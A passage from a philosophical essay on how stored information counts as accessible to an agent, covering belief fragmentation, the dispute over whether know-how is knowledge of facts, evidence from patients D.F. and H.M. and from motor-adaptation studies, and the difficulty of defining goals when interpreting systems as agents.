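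Elga and Rayo reject the idea that people believe whatever appears in at least one row of the table. The philosopher David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar principle for knowledge, that someone knows something if any compartment of their mind does. Elga and Rayo's counterexample is the struggling crossword solver. In the row where "dreamt" has not come to mind, the claim that it is an English word with that spelling has a low probability. Its denial therefore has a high probability, since the two add up to 1. In the row where the word has come to mind, the claim has a high probability and its denial a low one. Under the one-row definition, the solver would believe both the claim and its denial. If belief instead required the information to be in every row, the solver would not believe that "dreamt" is a word.

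Elga and Rayo instead look at the table as a whole. We can appropriately say that someone believes there is beer in the fridge if that person's table predicts enough of the usual behaviour, such as going to the fridge for a beer, offering one to a guest and being surprised to find none. They call this a heuristic, and how much behaviour is enough remains vague. On this account, we can often say exactly what information Jack can use in each situation without having a yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it.

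Tables can also represent people whose beliefs conflict. Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Elga and Rayo give the example of a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. Another witness might pick beardless men and describe a bearded one. Calling both witnesses confused leaves out how their tables differ and which mistakes we should expect from each.

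### Tables that only list behaviour

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that dividing beliefs into fragments does not make a theory of belief more accurate or more explanatory. Elga and Rayo cite Norby, among others, for the worry that an access table may only list what someone is disposed to do. Jack's table could have one row for questions in the morning, another for questions in the afternoon, and eventually a row for every time anyone has asked him a question. Such a table would fit his past behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it.

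They reply that the conditions in a good table should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough for the table to be a reasonably systematic description. For example, a table that separates names from apartments predicts that Jack will also get stuck if he has to write on a form who lives in 23-H. A table that only recorded past occasions would make no predictions about new ones like this.

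One could make this balance exact by counting bits, as Finzi and colleagues do when they choose a model of some data. Suppose Jack answers 100 questions about his neighbours, getting 48 out of 50 right when given the name and 2 out of 50 right when given the apartment. A table with a row for each question takes 100 bits, one for each success or failure. A table with a single row would give only his overall success rate of 50%, so recording his results would also take 100 bits. With one row for names and one for apartments, recording them takes about 24 bits, plus the few needed to write down the rows.

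This answers the worry about lists but not Norby's broader complaint, because even a systematic description of behaviour may leave out its causes. Elga and Rayo accept this limit and point out that ordinary decision theory also assigns degrees of belief without describing what goes on in people's heads. The memory experiments suggest what a fuller explanation would include, since they connect what people can use in a test with how they studied.

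### Too much logic in each row

Although each row of a table obeys the laws of probability, Elga and Rayo can represent logical mistakes by treating ignorance of logic as ignorance about how sentences work. In some possible worlds people use the word "and" differently, so a row can allow that "It is sunny and windy" might be true while "It is sunny" is false. Elga and Rayo require the logical words to behave normally only in sentences that the agent has in mind in that row's condition. Each obvious step of logic then appears in some row of a competent agent's table, but no row has to contain them all.

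Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that each row still contains too much logic. The philosopher Andrea Onofri adapts their argument in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in the 2025 volume of the journal Manuscrito. Suppose that a formula s1 obviously entails s2, and that s2 obviously entails s3, but that the agent cannot see that s1 entails s3. In some condition c, the agent can answer questions about both of the obvious steps. The row for c therefore rules out exceptions to either step:

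P_c(s1 true and s2 false) = 0

P_c(s2 true and s3 false) = 0

Now take any world where s1 is true and s3 is false. If s2 is true there, the world is an exception to the step from s2 to s3. If s2 is false, it is an exception to the step from s1 to s2. The row has ruled out both, so

P_c(s1 true and s3 false) = 0

The row therefore implies that the agent also has the information that s1 entails s3 and should be able to say so in c. By repeating the argument, we can reach the conclusion of any proof whose steps are all in one row. The agent may lack this information in other rows, but that doesn't help, because the agent may be unable to answer the hard question in any situation.

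A defender could say that nobody has all the steps in one row. Bjerring and Tang reply that if information can be scattered without limit, we can't predict even the simplest reasoning. For example, we couldn't predict that someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that Rome has many fountains if it is hot, will conclude that it has many fountains. Another defence is that people can know a rule without recognising every case of it. A student may know that every formula of the form "A → (B → A)" is true and still miss a long and complicated example. Bjerring and Tang answer that this usually happens because the student hasn't grasped the structure of the example, whereas the agent in their argument understands all the sentences involved.

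Elga and Rayo's best defence is probably their restriction to sentences that the agent has in mind. Someone thinking about s1 and s2 may not be thinking about s3. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to accept when the new sentence consists entirely of familiar parts, since someone who has S1 and S2 in mind can easily form "S1 and S2", and then "S2, and S1 and S2". Their objection is fair for the first few sentences in the series. But the series never ends, and nobody has the thousandth sentence in mind, so there must be a point at which the agent no longer has the next sentence in mind. To locate that point, we would need to know how much the agent can think about at once, which an access table doesn't include.

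The argument also assumes that the agent is certain of each step. If the agent allows a 1 per cent chance of an exception to each step, the chance of an exception can reach 2 per cent after two steps and 100 per cent after 100. Dretske required a probability of 1 to prevent this loss along a chain. The loss is realistic here, because people become less sure of a conclusion as a proof gets longer. But it can't explain why a chess player who is certain of the rules and can see every piece overlooks a checkmate in two moves.

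Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, uses the case of a chess player who misses a checkmate to argue that fragmentation is too crude. If somebody explains the checkmate afterwards, none of the steps is new to the player. People can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. In his view, the general problem is how to retrieve information in the right format from a store that holds it in many formats.

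Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek offer another option, which is to make belief relative to questions. In their models, which Elga and Rayo describe briefly, a question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" groups them by apartment, while "Who lives in 23-H?" groups them by name, and Jack can answer only one of these questions. This is a principled way to separate the conditions in his table, but it may still imply that people know more logic than they do if a single question covers every formula in a long proof.

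### Limits on processing

Onofri proposes to explain all failures of access by limits on how a system processes what it represents, without dividing its beliefs. He describes a machine that receives two formulas and applies a rule of inference to the first. If this produces the second formula within a fixed time, the machine reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops. Suppose the obvious steps from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3 take one second each, and the machine has a second and a half. It will report that s1 entails s2 and that s2 entails s3, but it will run out of time before deriving s3 from s1. The machine therefore behaves like the agent in Bjerring and Tang's argument, and we can explain why without giving it a coherent set of probabilities.

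Onofri adapts a definition of access from Stalnaker. A system has access to information i in condition c, for the purpose of producing behaviour b, if it is disposed to make b depend on i in c, meaning that b would occur if i were the case and would not occur otherwise. The machine's report would depend on whether s1 entails s3 if it had three seconds, but not if it had a second and a half, so it would have access to that information only with the longer time.

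On this definition, an agent can have limited access to information without having divided beliefs. Once C determines the output of Stalnaker's parity machine, nothing the machine does in any situation depends on whether the first number is odd, even though A still registers it. A fragment of belief would have to guide behaviour in at least some situations. The definition still supports Elga and Rayo on indexing, because it mentions both a condition and a behaviour. It drops only their assumption that everything an agent can use in one condition forms a coherent picture of the world. An access table can still record when an agent has access, while an account of processing explains why.

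Because access is a disposition, information can be accessible even if nobody ever uses it, like the map that sank with its ship. But Onofri's definition does not require the behaviour to serve a goal. The player who always opens the door after the one recorded in the notebook has access by this definition but never finds the prize. To connect access with a goal, we have to add that the behaviour makes success more likely.

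The definition is also strict. A player who follows the notebook that is right 70 per cent of the time would seem to have no access, because the choice does not fully depend on the prize's position. The scrambled comparison instead gives this player a gain of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45.

Onofri acknowledges that the account is incomplete. It needs a principle specifying the conditions in which, and the behaviours for which, information must be accessible to count as a belief. Requiring access in all conditions and for all behaviours would be too demanding, since Jack would then not believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. The account also needs evidence about how people process stored information, including how much effort different inferences take. For now, it explains the machine, whose limits Onofri stipulated, much better than it explains the chess player.

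The behaviour in the definition can be an action as well as an answer to a question. Onofri uses Rayo's example of a farmer who needs to fence a square field and knows how much fencing one side requires. At the shop, she loads her cart until it holds four times that amount. She may be unable to state the rule about squares, but when she stops loading depends on whether she has enough for all four sides.

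## Know-how and bodily skill

Like the farmer with her cart, cyclists, pianists and people tying their shoelaces act on rules that they may be unable to state. A skill may therefore be stored information that its owner can reach only by acting. Whether this is right depends partly on an older dispute about whether know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, is knowledge of facts or something of another kind.

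### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is not knowledge of facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) quotes his description of the view he opposed, that minds mainly find answers to questions and then apply them.

Ryle argued that some intelligent action doesn't begin with considering a fact, because otherwise nobody could act intelligently. Considering rules is itself something people can do well or badly. A chess player, for example, may waste time on rules about endgames while the queen is under attack. If acting intelligently always required first considering a suitable rule, the player would have to consider a further rule about which rules to think of, then another about that one, and so on without end, and could never make a move.

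In an earlier lecture he described a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still can't make the inference. Another fact won't help, because the pupil has to learn to draw the conclusion. Onofri's machine never had this problem, because its rule of inference was part of how it worked, not one of the formulas it received.

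### Polanyi and the bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, thought scientists depend heavily on skills they cannot put into words. According to LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, he held that a skilled performer follows "rules which are not known as such to the person following them". Apprentices pick up these rules by imitating a master, who may not know them either, so an art that nobody practises for a generation disappears.

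Polanyi's best example is cycling. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v stays balanced on a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At twice the speed it is about 58 metres. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

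ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes a similar case. Friends of Destin Sandlin built him a bicycle with handlebars that turn the front wheel the opposite way. He understood the mechanism but could not ride the bicycle until he had practised every day for eight months. His young son needed two weeks. Sandlin could then no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though the old skill came back after 15 minutes. This is one man's experience and not an experiment, but understanding the mechanism did not give him the skill, and he evidently still had the old skill during the 15 minutes when he could not use it.

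Polanyi's claim that such rules are unspecifiable is less clear. LSE distinguishes a weak reading, that people can follow the rules without stating them, from a strong one, that nobody could state them. The cyclist's formula supports only the weak reading, since Polanyi could write it down. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to doubt the strong reading. He argued that if people know how to do something, there must be an answer to how they do it, even if they can't say what it is. An observer with a slow-motion camera may be able to find that answer when the performer can't.

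Even the weak reading depends on what counts as words. Stanley and Krakauer describe a boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't explain his method. He can still swing his fists at one and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." The boxer has stated what he knows if sentences containing "this" count. Excluding such sentences would mean that much ordinary factual knowledge can't be stated either, such as the knowledge that this unfamiliar object is partly hidden from view.

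### Knowing a way to ride

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if they know that a particular way of riding is a way for them to ride, and they think of that way under a practical mode of presentation.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and it can affect what a person does. A man who sees his own reflection in a shop window, but doesn't recognize it, may think, "That man's coat is on fire." He has learned something about himself, but he won't take the coat off until he thinks of it as his own. Similarly, a spectator who watches a cyclist and thinks "That is a way to ride" may have the relevant fact but not think of it in a way that would help her ride.

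Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by denying that people have to consider a fact in order to use it. Someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it, usually without thinking about it. If "considering" includes this automatic use, then it is not something people do intelligently or stupidly, any more than digestion is, and the regress still stops. This seems right, so Ryle's argument works only against the view that skilled people consult rules as they act.

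The practical mode of presentation is harder to accept, because Stanley and Williamson say little about what it is. If thinking of w in a practical way just means being able to ride, then the ability alone explains knowing how, and the fact adds nothing. They can reply that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, so knowing how is different from being able. Like the passenger locked in a cabin with a good chart, she has the information in a suitable form but can't use it for any goal that requires playing.

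Elga and Rayo suggest that knowing a fact about riding and knowing how to ride may differ in the actions for which a person has the information available. Both sides can accept this description. Followers of Ryle can treat the difference as one between two kinds of knowledge, while followers of Stanley and Williamson can say that having information under a practical mode of presentation is having it available for riding. The access tables that described Jack's memory can represent either view, with one row for doing and another for saying.

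Elga and Rayo ask whether your usual way of tying your shoes involves looping the lace around your right thumb. Many people can't answer immediately, although they must have the information in some form, since they tie their shoes every day. Elga and Rayo think it is part of a sequence of movements in memory, and that people have to perform or imagine the sequence to retrieve it. Doing so turns the information into a form they can put into words, much as a navigator can turn a video of the coast into a map.

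To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. This moves the wheels out to the left from under the rider, so the bicycle leans right, into the turn. Competent cyclists do this at every corner, yet most would tell a learner to do the opposite. Their rows for riding and for explaining therefore contain contrary information, like those of the confused witness, but here the row for riding is right and the row for explaining is wrong.

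Still, an access table cannot show that the cyclist stores the rule about steering left, because the handlebars may move the same way if the rider just shifts their weight and reacts to how the bicycle tips. Even a riderless bicycle can stay upright for a while by steering in the direction it is falling. To find out whether people have information that they can use only in action, we need cases where researchers can control the information.

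### Patient D.F.

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call D.F. She could still see colours and textures but could no longer recognise objects by their shape. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she could not even tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area.

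*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes a test in which researchers set a large slot in an upright disc at random angles. D.F.'s reports of the angle showed little or no relation to the real one, but she had no difficulty when asked to reach out and put her hand or a card through the slot. Video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it began to move, so she wasn't finding the angle by bumping into the edges.

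D.F. also failed at tasks that required no words, so language was not the obstacle. With her arm held still, she could not turn a plaque to match the slot, yet she could post it through the slot accurately. She used her hand in both tasks, and only the purpose of the movement changed. Similarly, her finger and thumb opened to suit a block's width when she reached to pick it up, but when she tried to show the width with them, she did no better than chance.

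She was slightly but significantly worse at posting cards than 20 people of similar age. However, the difference between what she could do and what she could report was far larger than theirs. To explain this difference, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the brain processes vision in two streams, one for perceiving objects and another for controlling movements, and that her accident had mainly damaged the perception stream.

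The psychologist Thomas Schenk has challenged this explanation twice. In *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F*, Schenk (2006) found that D.F. did well on both perceptual and motor tasks that required positions relative to her hand, and badly on both when they required positions relative to other objects. If so, "for acting" and "for reporting" are the wrong labels for her two rows, but she would still have information that she could use in some tasks and not in others.

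*No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012) raises a more serious challenge. When people grasp a block, they feel how wide it is, and D.F. might have used this to correct her faulty vision on later attempts. Schenk had her reach for a block she saw in a mirror, with nothing behind the mirror where the block seemed to be. With no block to feel, she no longer opened her fingers wider for wider blocks.

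Whitwell and colleagues think that reaching for nothing turns the task into a pantomime, which requires the conscious picture of the block that D.F. lacks. They repeated the test with a real object of constant width behind the mirror, while the width of the block in the mirror varied from trial to trial. As in a scrambled comparison, D.F. still touched something each time, but touch gave her no information about the block she saw. Her grip again matched that block's width. The researchers also let her pick up each block straight after estimating its width, and her estimates didn't improve. These results make it unlikely that touch explains her ability, though they come from the researchers whose theory Schenk was criticizing.

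D.F. could therefore act on information that she could not report, but it is doubtful that she had stored it. When researchers took a block away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer reflected its width, whereas other people's grips still did after 30 seconds. With the slot, a delay did not always impair her performance. She still had a way of turning sight into movement from before the accident, but it needed new information each time. It was also only part of what people usually mean by skill. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she could grasp objects well but did not choose the best part to hold for using them, as one has to with a hammer.

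### H.M. and the two parts of skill

H.M., an American patient whose epilepsy surgery left him unable to remember new events, still stored something from practicing a new skill. In an experiment by the psychologist Brenda Milner, he traced the outline of a star with a pencil while he could see his hand only in a mirror. The mirror makes the task awkward at first because familiar movements take the pencil the wrong way. H.M. improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered having done the task before nor found it familiar.

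Many neuroscientists took this as evidence that declarative memory, for facts people can state, is separate from procedural memory, for skills. On that reading, H.M. had the skill without any facts. Stanley and Krakauer object that the experimenter told him each day what to do. He forgot the instructions afterwards, but he used them while drawing.

They find the same pattern in a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave patients with amnesia unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each time. A tennis player who needed to be told what a racket is for before every match would not count as skilled.

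They conclude that skill has two parts. One is knowledge of what to do, which lets a person choose and begin the right action. The other is motor acuity, the precision and smoothness that movements gain with practice, which they compare to getting better at seeing small differences. H.M. could improve his acuity but could not build up knowledge about the task. Healthy people can do both, and can notice, for instance, that a tool works better with the elbow in.

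The argument does show that a skill requires some knowledge of facts. But H.M. presumably received much the same instructions on the third day as on the first, so the instructions can't explain why he drew better. Whatever explains the improvement must have lasted from one day to the next, even though he couldn't report it. The instructions acted more like an elicitation condition, which enabled him to use what he had stored. The facts needed to start are also rather basic. A beginner knows that one serves by throwing up the ball and hitting it, so this knowledge can't be what separates a beginner from a champion.

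Stanley and Krakauer have a better answer to that when they discuss experts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus believed that experts simply see what to do, and he compared rules to training wheels, which cyclists have to give up to ride well. Stanley and Krakauer reply that a good tennis player keeps making choices, such as switching to a drop shot after noticing where the opponent is standing. High jumpers had to learn of the Fosbury flop, then a new technique, before they could practise it. On this view, people repeatedly use knowledge to choose an action and then refine it through practice.

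The commentary *Knowledge and skill* finds an apparent contradiction in the argument that skill depends on knowledge, because the argument starts by treating the two as different kinds of thing. This criticism seems too strong if we distinguish a skill from its components, since a skill may depend on knowledge even though acuity, one component, does not consist of knowledge. On this view, H.M. retained a component of skill. Whether that component counts as stored information depends on whether his improved movements were adapted to the particular mirror. They almost certainly were, because movements that suit a mirror would spoil ordinary drawing.

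### When practice spoils a correct strategy

A 2006 experiment shows that practice can change a person's movements in a direction they don't want, which is a reason not to treat motor acuity simply as information in the service of the person's goals. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer had 18 people move a cursor from the centre of a screen by turning their wrist. Eight targets surrounded the centre, 45 degrees apart, and in each trial people had to hit the one that lit up.

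After some normal practice, the computer rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. One group made two movements like this and missed by about 45 degrees. The researchers then explained the rotation and told them to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise. Their errors immediately fell almost to zero. But as they carried on, the cursor drifted further and further clockwise from the target, towards the neighbour they were aiming at. They could not say why they were getting worse, and all of them found it frustrating.

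Some simple arithmetic explains the drift. Measure angles clockwise from the target that lit up. The person aims at 45 degrees and the computer subtracts 45. Let a be the adjustment that practice adds to the hand's direction without the person noticing. The cursor then goes to 45 − 45 + a = a, so

distance from the target = a

distance from the point of aim = 45 − a

Before any practice, a is 0 and the cursor hits the target, but it lands 45 degrees from where the person aimed. If the adjustment depended only on misses from the target, there would be nothing to correct and the strategy would keep working. An adjustment that shrinks the gap between aim and cursor increases the distance from the target by the same amount, since the two always add up to 45 degrees.

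When told to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, people missed by an average of only 19 degrees, although the rotation was still on. This suggests that adaptation had reached about 26 degrees. After the rotation stopped, their first movements missed by 18.5 degrees in the other direction. Aiming at a neighbouring target without any rotation left no such after-effect, so these errors did not come from the habit of aiming to one side.

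The other group faced the rotation without being told of a strategy. Over the first 24 movements, the two groups' errors averaged 30.4 and 34.9 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so knowing the right answer made no detectable difference to early adaptation. Later the groups diverged, and the people without a strategy adapted more overall. Those with one became more erratic, perhaps because they were trying other ways to hit the target.

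Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the adaptation to a forward model, a process in the brain that predicts where a command to the muscles will send the cursor. The model predicts that the cursor will go to the neighbouring target, but the person sees it go elsewhere. This mismatch drives the adjustment, even though the person is pleased with the result.

The scrambled comparison shows what the learned adjustment of 26 degrees is good for. We suppose that the rotation could equally well go either way, and replace the adjustment with one of the same size in a random direction. People who aim straight at the target miss by 19 degrees with the true adjustment. With a random one they miss by 19 or 71, which averages 45, so the information is worth 26 degrees to them. People who use the strategy miss the target by 26 degrees whichever way the adjustment goes, so the information is worth nothing to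 them, and they would be more accurate with no adjustment. But if we measure the distance from the point of aim, the information is worth 26 degrees in both cases. The information stored through practice served the goal of sending the cursor to the point of aim, and it served the person's own goal of hitting the target only when they aimed straight at it.

Later research suggests that this mismatch may not be the only thing that drives unconscious adaptation. According to *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, conscious strategies and implicit adaptation compete, and both respond to task errors, meaning misses from a target. Task errors may have contributed here too, because people were aiming at a visible neighbouring target and missing it may have counted as an error. Even then, the adaptation would have been responding to misses from a target that the person did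 not want to hit.

The mix of strategy and adaptation also affects what people can do next, even when it can't be inferred from their success in training. In *Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation*, two groups learned to compensate for a distorted cursor equally quickly and completely. The group that relied more on conscious strategy did better when moving a new distance in the practised direction, while the group that relied more on implicit adaptation did better in new directions.

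### Screws and walking machines

If practice can improve movements regardless of what a person wants, perhaps an account of skill can leave goals out. The commenter who suggested the goal-relative definition of accessible information also proposed that know-how is an object's ability to take part successfully in a pattern. A cyclist takes part in the pattern of riding and a screw in the pattern of fastening, so the commenter credited even a screw with know-how. Flint liked the idea that knowledge is a capacity to harmonise with a particular environment, because it might avoid having to define what pursuing a goal is. He added that a screw that fits shares mutual information with the hole.

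Whether a screw carries information about its hole depends on the other screws and holes. Suppose a workshop drills holes in four sizes, equally often, and supplies each with a matching screw. The screw and the hole share 2 bits. Swapping the screw for a random one from the same stock lowers the chance of a fit from 1 to 0.25, so having the right screw adds 0.75, as in the example of the notebook and the doors. Now suppose the workshop makes only one size. Every screw still fits, but it shares no information with its hole, and swapping it makes no difference. A lump of putty can fill any hole, but it carries no information about the hole until someone pushes it in. Something can therefore take part in a pattern with or without stored information.

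A walking machine is a harder test because its behaviour looks skilled. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensors or controller. Gravity supplies the energy, and the legs swing like pendulums. Once someone starts the machine properly, it settles into a steady gait and can recover from a small push, but a larger push makes it fall over. If each step leaves 60 per cent of a small disturbance, for example, about 8 per cent remains after five steps.

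A human walker might use sight, balance and memory to recover in this way, but the machine recovers because of the lengths and weights of its legs. McGeer had to choose proportions that would work. An engineer could therefore create mutual information between legs and slopes by building a different machine for each slope, but the engineer would have done the matching. If we say that the machine knows how to walk, we fail to distinguish having a skill from having a suitable shape.

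One way to restore the difference is to require improvement through experience. The screw and the walking machine both fail this test. The machine's gait becomes steadier over the first few steps, but if someone picks it up and starts it again in the same way, it wobbles just as before. H.M.'s improvement, by contrast, lasted until the next day.

A pair of leather shoes meets even this stricter requirement. With wear, they come to fit their owner better, and the improvement lasts overnight. Their shape also comes to carry information about the owner's feet, since shoes worn in by someone else would pinch. The requirement also excludes some plausible cases, such as a foal's ability to stand within hours of birth, with very little practice. Stanley and Krakauer accept such exclusions because they hold that having a skill requires training beyond a basic level. They quote Ryle's remark that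 saying a person can swim implies that they learned to, but saying a puppy can swim does not. Requiring improvement separates what an individual has acquired from what it was born or built with, but it doesn't separate learning to ride a bicycle from wearing in a shoe.

Aristotle offers a better test, revived by Stanley and Krakauer, which is whether someone can make mistakes on purpose. A doctor knows how to cause disease as well as cure it, and Ryle's clown trips at the right moment without hurting himself. The clown uses what he knows about walking in order to fall, just as Jack would use Beatrice Ogden's address to be sure of misleading a burglar. Neither McGeer's machine nor the shoes can make mistakes on purpose. The adaptation in the cursor experiment also fails the test, because people could not turn it off even when it was spoiling their aim. This fits the view that adaptation is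 only one component of skill.

But a deliberate mistake fails by one standard and succeeds by another, so the test also depends on goals. The commenter's proposal already depended on them, because it used the word "successfully". A screw that is too wide still takes part in a pattern, that of jamming, and a machine that falls over follows the laws of mechanics as exactly as one that walks. We have to decide which outcomes count as success before we can say that the screw should fit and the machine should stay upright.

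## Why the goal is hard to specify

The commenter defined accessible information as information that helps an agent meet a goal predicate. Flint replied that he had also come to connect knowledge with usefulness for a goal, and that the only problem was that someone now had to define a goal predicate. Calling it a condition that each outcome either meets or fails leaves open what counts as an outcome, how long the agent has, and which situations it should be able to handle. Each of these choices can change which information counts as accessible.

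### States, histories and deadlines

A goal can concern the state of the world at one moment or everything that happened on the way there. Suppose a boat has to be at a village at noon, and its chart shows the boundary of a bird reserve. If someone redraws the boundary on the chart at random, the boat takes a different route but still arrives on time, so the charted boundary is useless for this goal. If the goal is to be at the village at noon without having entered the reserve, the charted boundary becomes useful, even though the boat ends up in the same place.

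In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define goals over whole histories of states and actions. Their basic goals are conditions that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. They combine these into sequences, which must be completed in order, and into alternatives, where any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to carry out a fixed series of repairs or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

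Even this simple language needs exact rules. Suppose the goal is to reach the harbour eventually and be at the fuel dock at the next step. A boat visits the harbour, then the village, then returns to the harbour and goes straight to the fuel dock. Under the rules in Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the boat fails because "eventually" refers to its first visit to the harbour.

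"Eventually" also leaves the deadline unspecified, and the notebook's gain depends on the deadline. In the game with four doors, suppose the player opens the door in the notebook first and then tries the others. The first door is always right if the notebook is true, but with a scrambled notebook the player finds the prize within k doors with probability k/4. The notebook's gain is therefore 0.75 if the player may open one door, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three, and 0 for all four.

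Finally, we have to decide how much each situation counts. A boat entering a harbour keeps green marks on its right in Europe and on its left in the Americas. A helmsman who knows neither rule picks a side at random and is right half the time. If she learns the European rule and applies it everywhere, she is always right in Europe and always wrong in the Americas. If European harbours carry 80 per cent of the weight, learning the rule raises her chance of choosing the safe side from 0.5 to 0.8. If they carry 20 per cent, it lowers her chance to 0.2. Scrambling the colours would return her chance to 0.5 in both cases. The gain from seeing the true colours is therefore 0.3 under the first weighting and −0.3 under the second, although the mutual information between colour and safe side is about 0.28 bits under both.

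We could count harbours, the voyages a sailor is likely to make, or every conceivable rule about navigation marks. If we counted every rule, half would put green on the right, so learning would make no difference.

### A goal for every correlation

If any predicate at all may serve as the goal, the definition excludes almost nothing. Let T be a trace, such as the imprint on the computer's case, and F a fact, such as the position of the object. Write p(t,f) for the probability that they take the values t and f together. Scrambling the trace makes the two independent, so the probability of the pair becomes p(t)p(f). For any predicate G about the pair,

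gain = the sum of p(t,f) − p(t)p(f) over all pairs that meet G

Now let G be the predicate "this pair is more likely than it would be if the trace and the fact were independent". Every term in the sum is then positive, so the gain is positive unless no pair meets G. The actual distribution and the one under independence each add up to 1, so if no pair is more likely than under independence, none can be less likely either, and the trace and the fact must be independent. The gain from G is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two distributions, called the total variation distance, which is zero exactly when the mutual information is zero. So whenever a trace and a fact share any information, that information helps to meet some goal.

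Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the imprint matches its position 90 per cent of the time. The two matching pairs each have a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the imprint and position were independent, so G is "the imprint matches the position". The real imprint meets this goal with probability 0.9 and a scrambled one with probability 0.5, a gain of 0.4, so the computer's case again counts as "knowing" where the object is.

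Ignoring small gains would exclude a single spot on the case that is right 51 per cent of the time, but not a large collection of such spots. No predicate about the pair can gain more than the total variation distance, which limits the gain from one spot to 0.01. With 10,000 such spots, the majority vote is almost always right, and the goal "most spots match the position" has a gain of 0.48.

A better objection is that the case doesn't do anything, because the imprint is both the record and the outcome. Requiring the outcome to be something outside the record, such as the light the case reflects, would exclude only traces with no lasting effects. If the imprint affects the reflected light enough for the light to carry some information about the object's position, and nothing else connects the light to the position, the same proof applies to them.

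If any goal is allowed, no use of information counts as misuse. The player who always opens the door after the one in the notebook succeeds perfectly at the goal of opening the door after the one with the prize, with a gain of 0.75. The definition then reduces to the minimal sense of knowing from which the commenter started, where sharing information is enough. The definition therefore depends mostly on the commenter's requirement that the goal be significant.

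### One course, two explanations

Even with a short list of sensible goals, a second difficulty remains, because an agent's actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs. Suppose there are two harbours, A and B, one to the north and one to the south, with both arrangements equally likely. A helmsman has a map marked with a cross, in a notation that only he can read. The cross is always at A, and he always steers for it. He would do this if he wanted to reach A and the map were true, but also if he wanted to reach B and the map were false because the cross was supposed to mark B.

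We can't learn whether his goal is A or B by scrambling the map, because he follows the cross either way. If his goal is A, he gets there every time with the real map and half the time with a scrambled one, so the gain is 0.5 and the map gives him useful information. If his goal is B, he never gets there with the real map but still does half the time with a scrambled one, so the gain is −0.5 and the map gives him harmful misinformation.

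We could watch what he does when he arrives at A. Someone who wanted B would presumably leave again. But if goals can be about whole histories, leaving A for B also fits the goal of visiting A first and then B.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system's goal and the environment it supposedly believes it is in as a single package. A package is a permissible interpretation if the system's behaviour would give it the best chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal if nothing the system does affects its chance of success. There are usually many interpretations, which they regard as a strength of their approach.

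The two halves of a package depend closely on each other. Suppose an aircraft has two parcels for a camp, which is in the north with probability 0.7 and in the south with probability 0.3. The crew needs to get at least one parcel to the camp but can't see where the parcels land. They drop the first in the north and then fly south. One observer says the crew still thinks the camp is probably in the north and is covering the other possibility. Another says the crew now believes the camp is in the south, as they would if they assumed the first drop had failed. The second explanation works because what the crew does next only matters if they haven't already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that this kind of explanation is always available for an optimal system without memory limits. They also show how to build an alternative package in which beliefs change in the ordinary way.

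Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a physical system and a fully specified decision problem with hidden facts. They check whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about those facts and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. Checking the internal states can rule out interpretations that behaviour alone would allow, but the investigator has to supply the problem, including the goal. McGregor and colleagues note that a closely related method does not give unique interpretations either.

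### Why simplicity does not separate them

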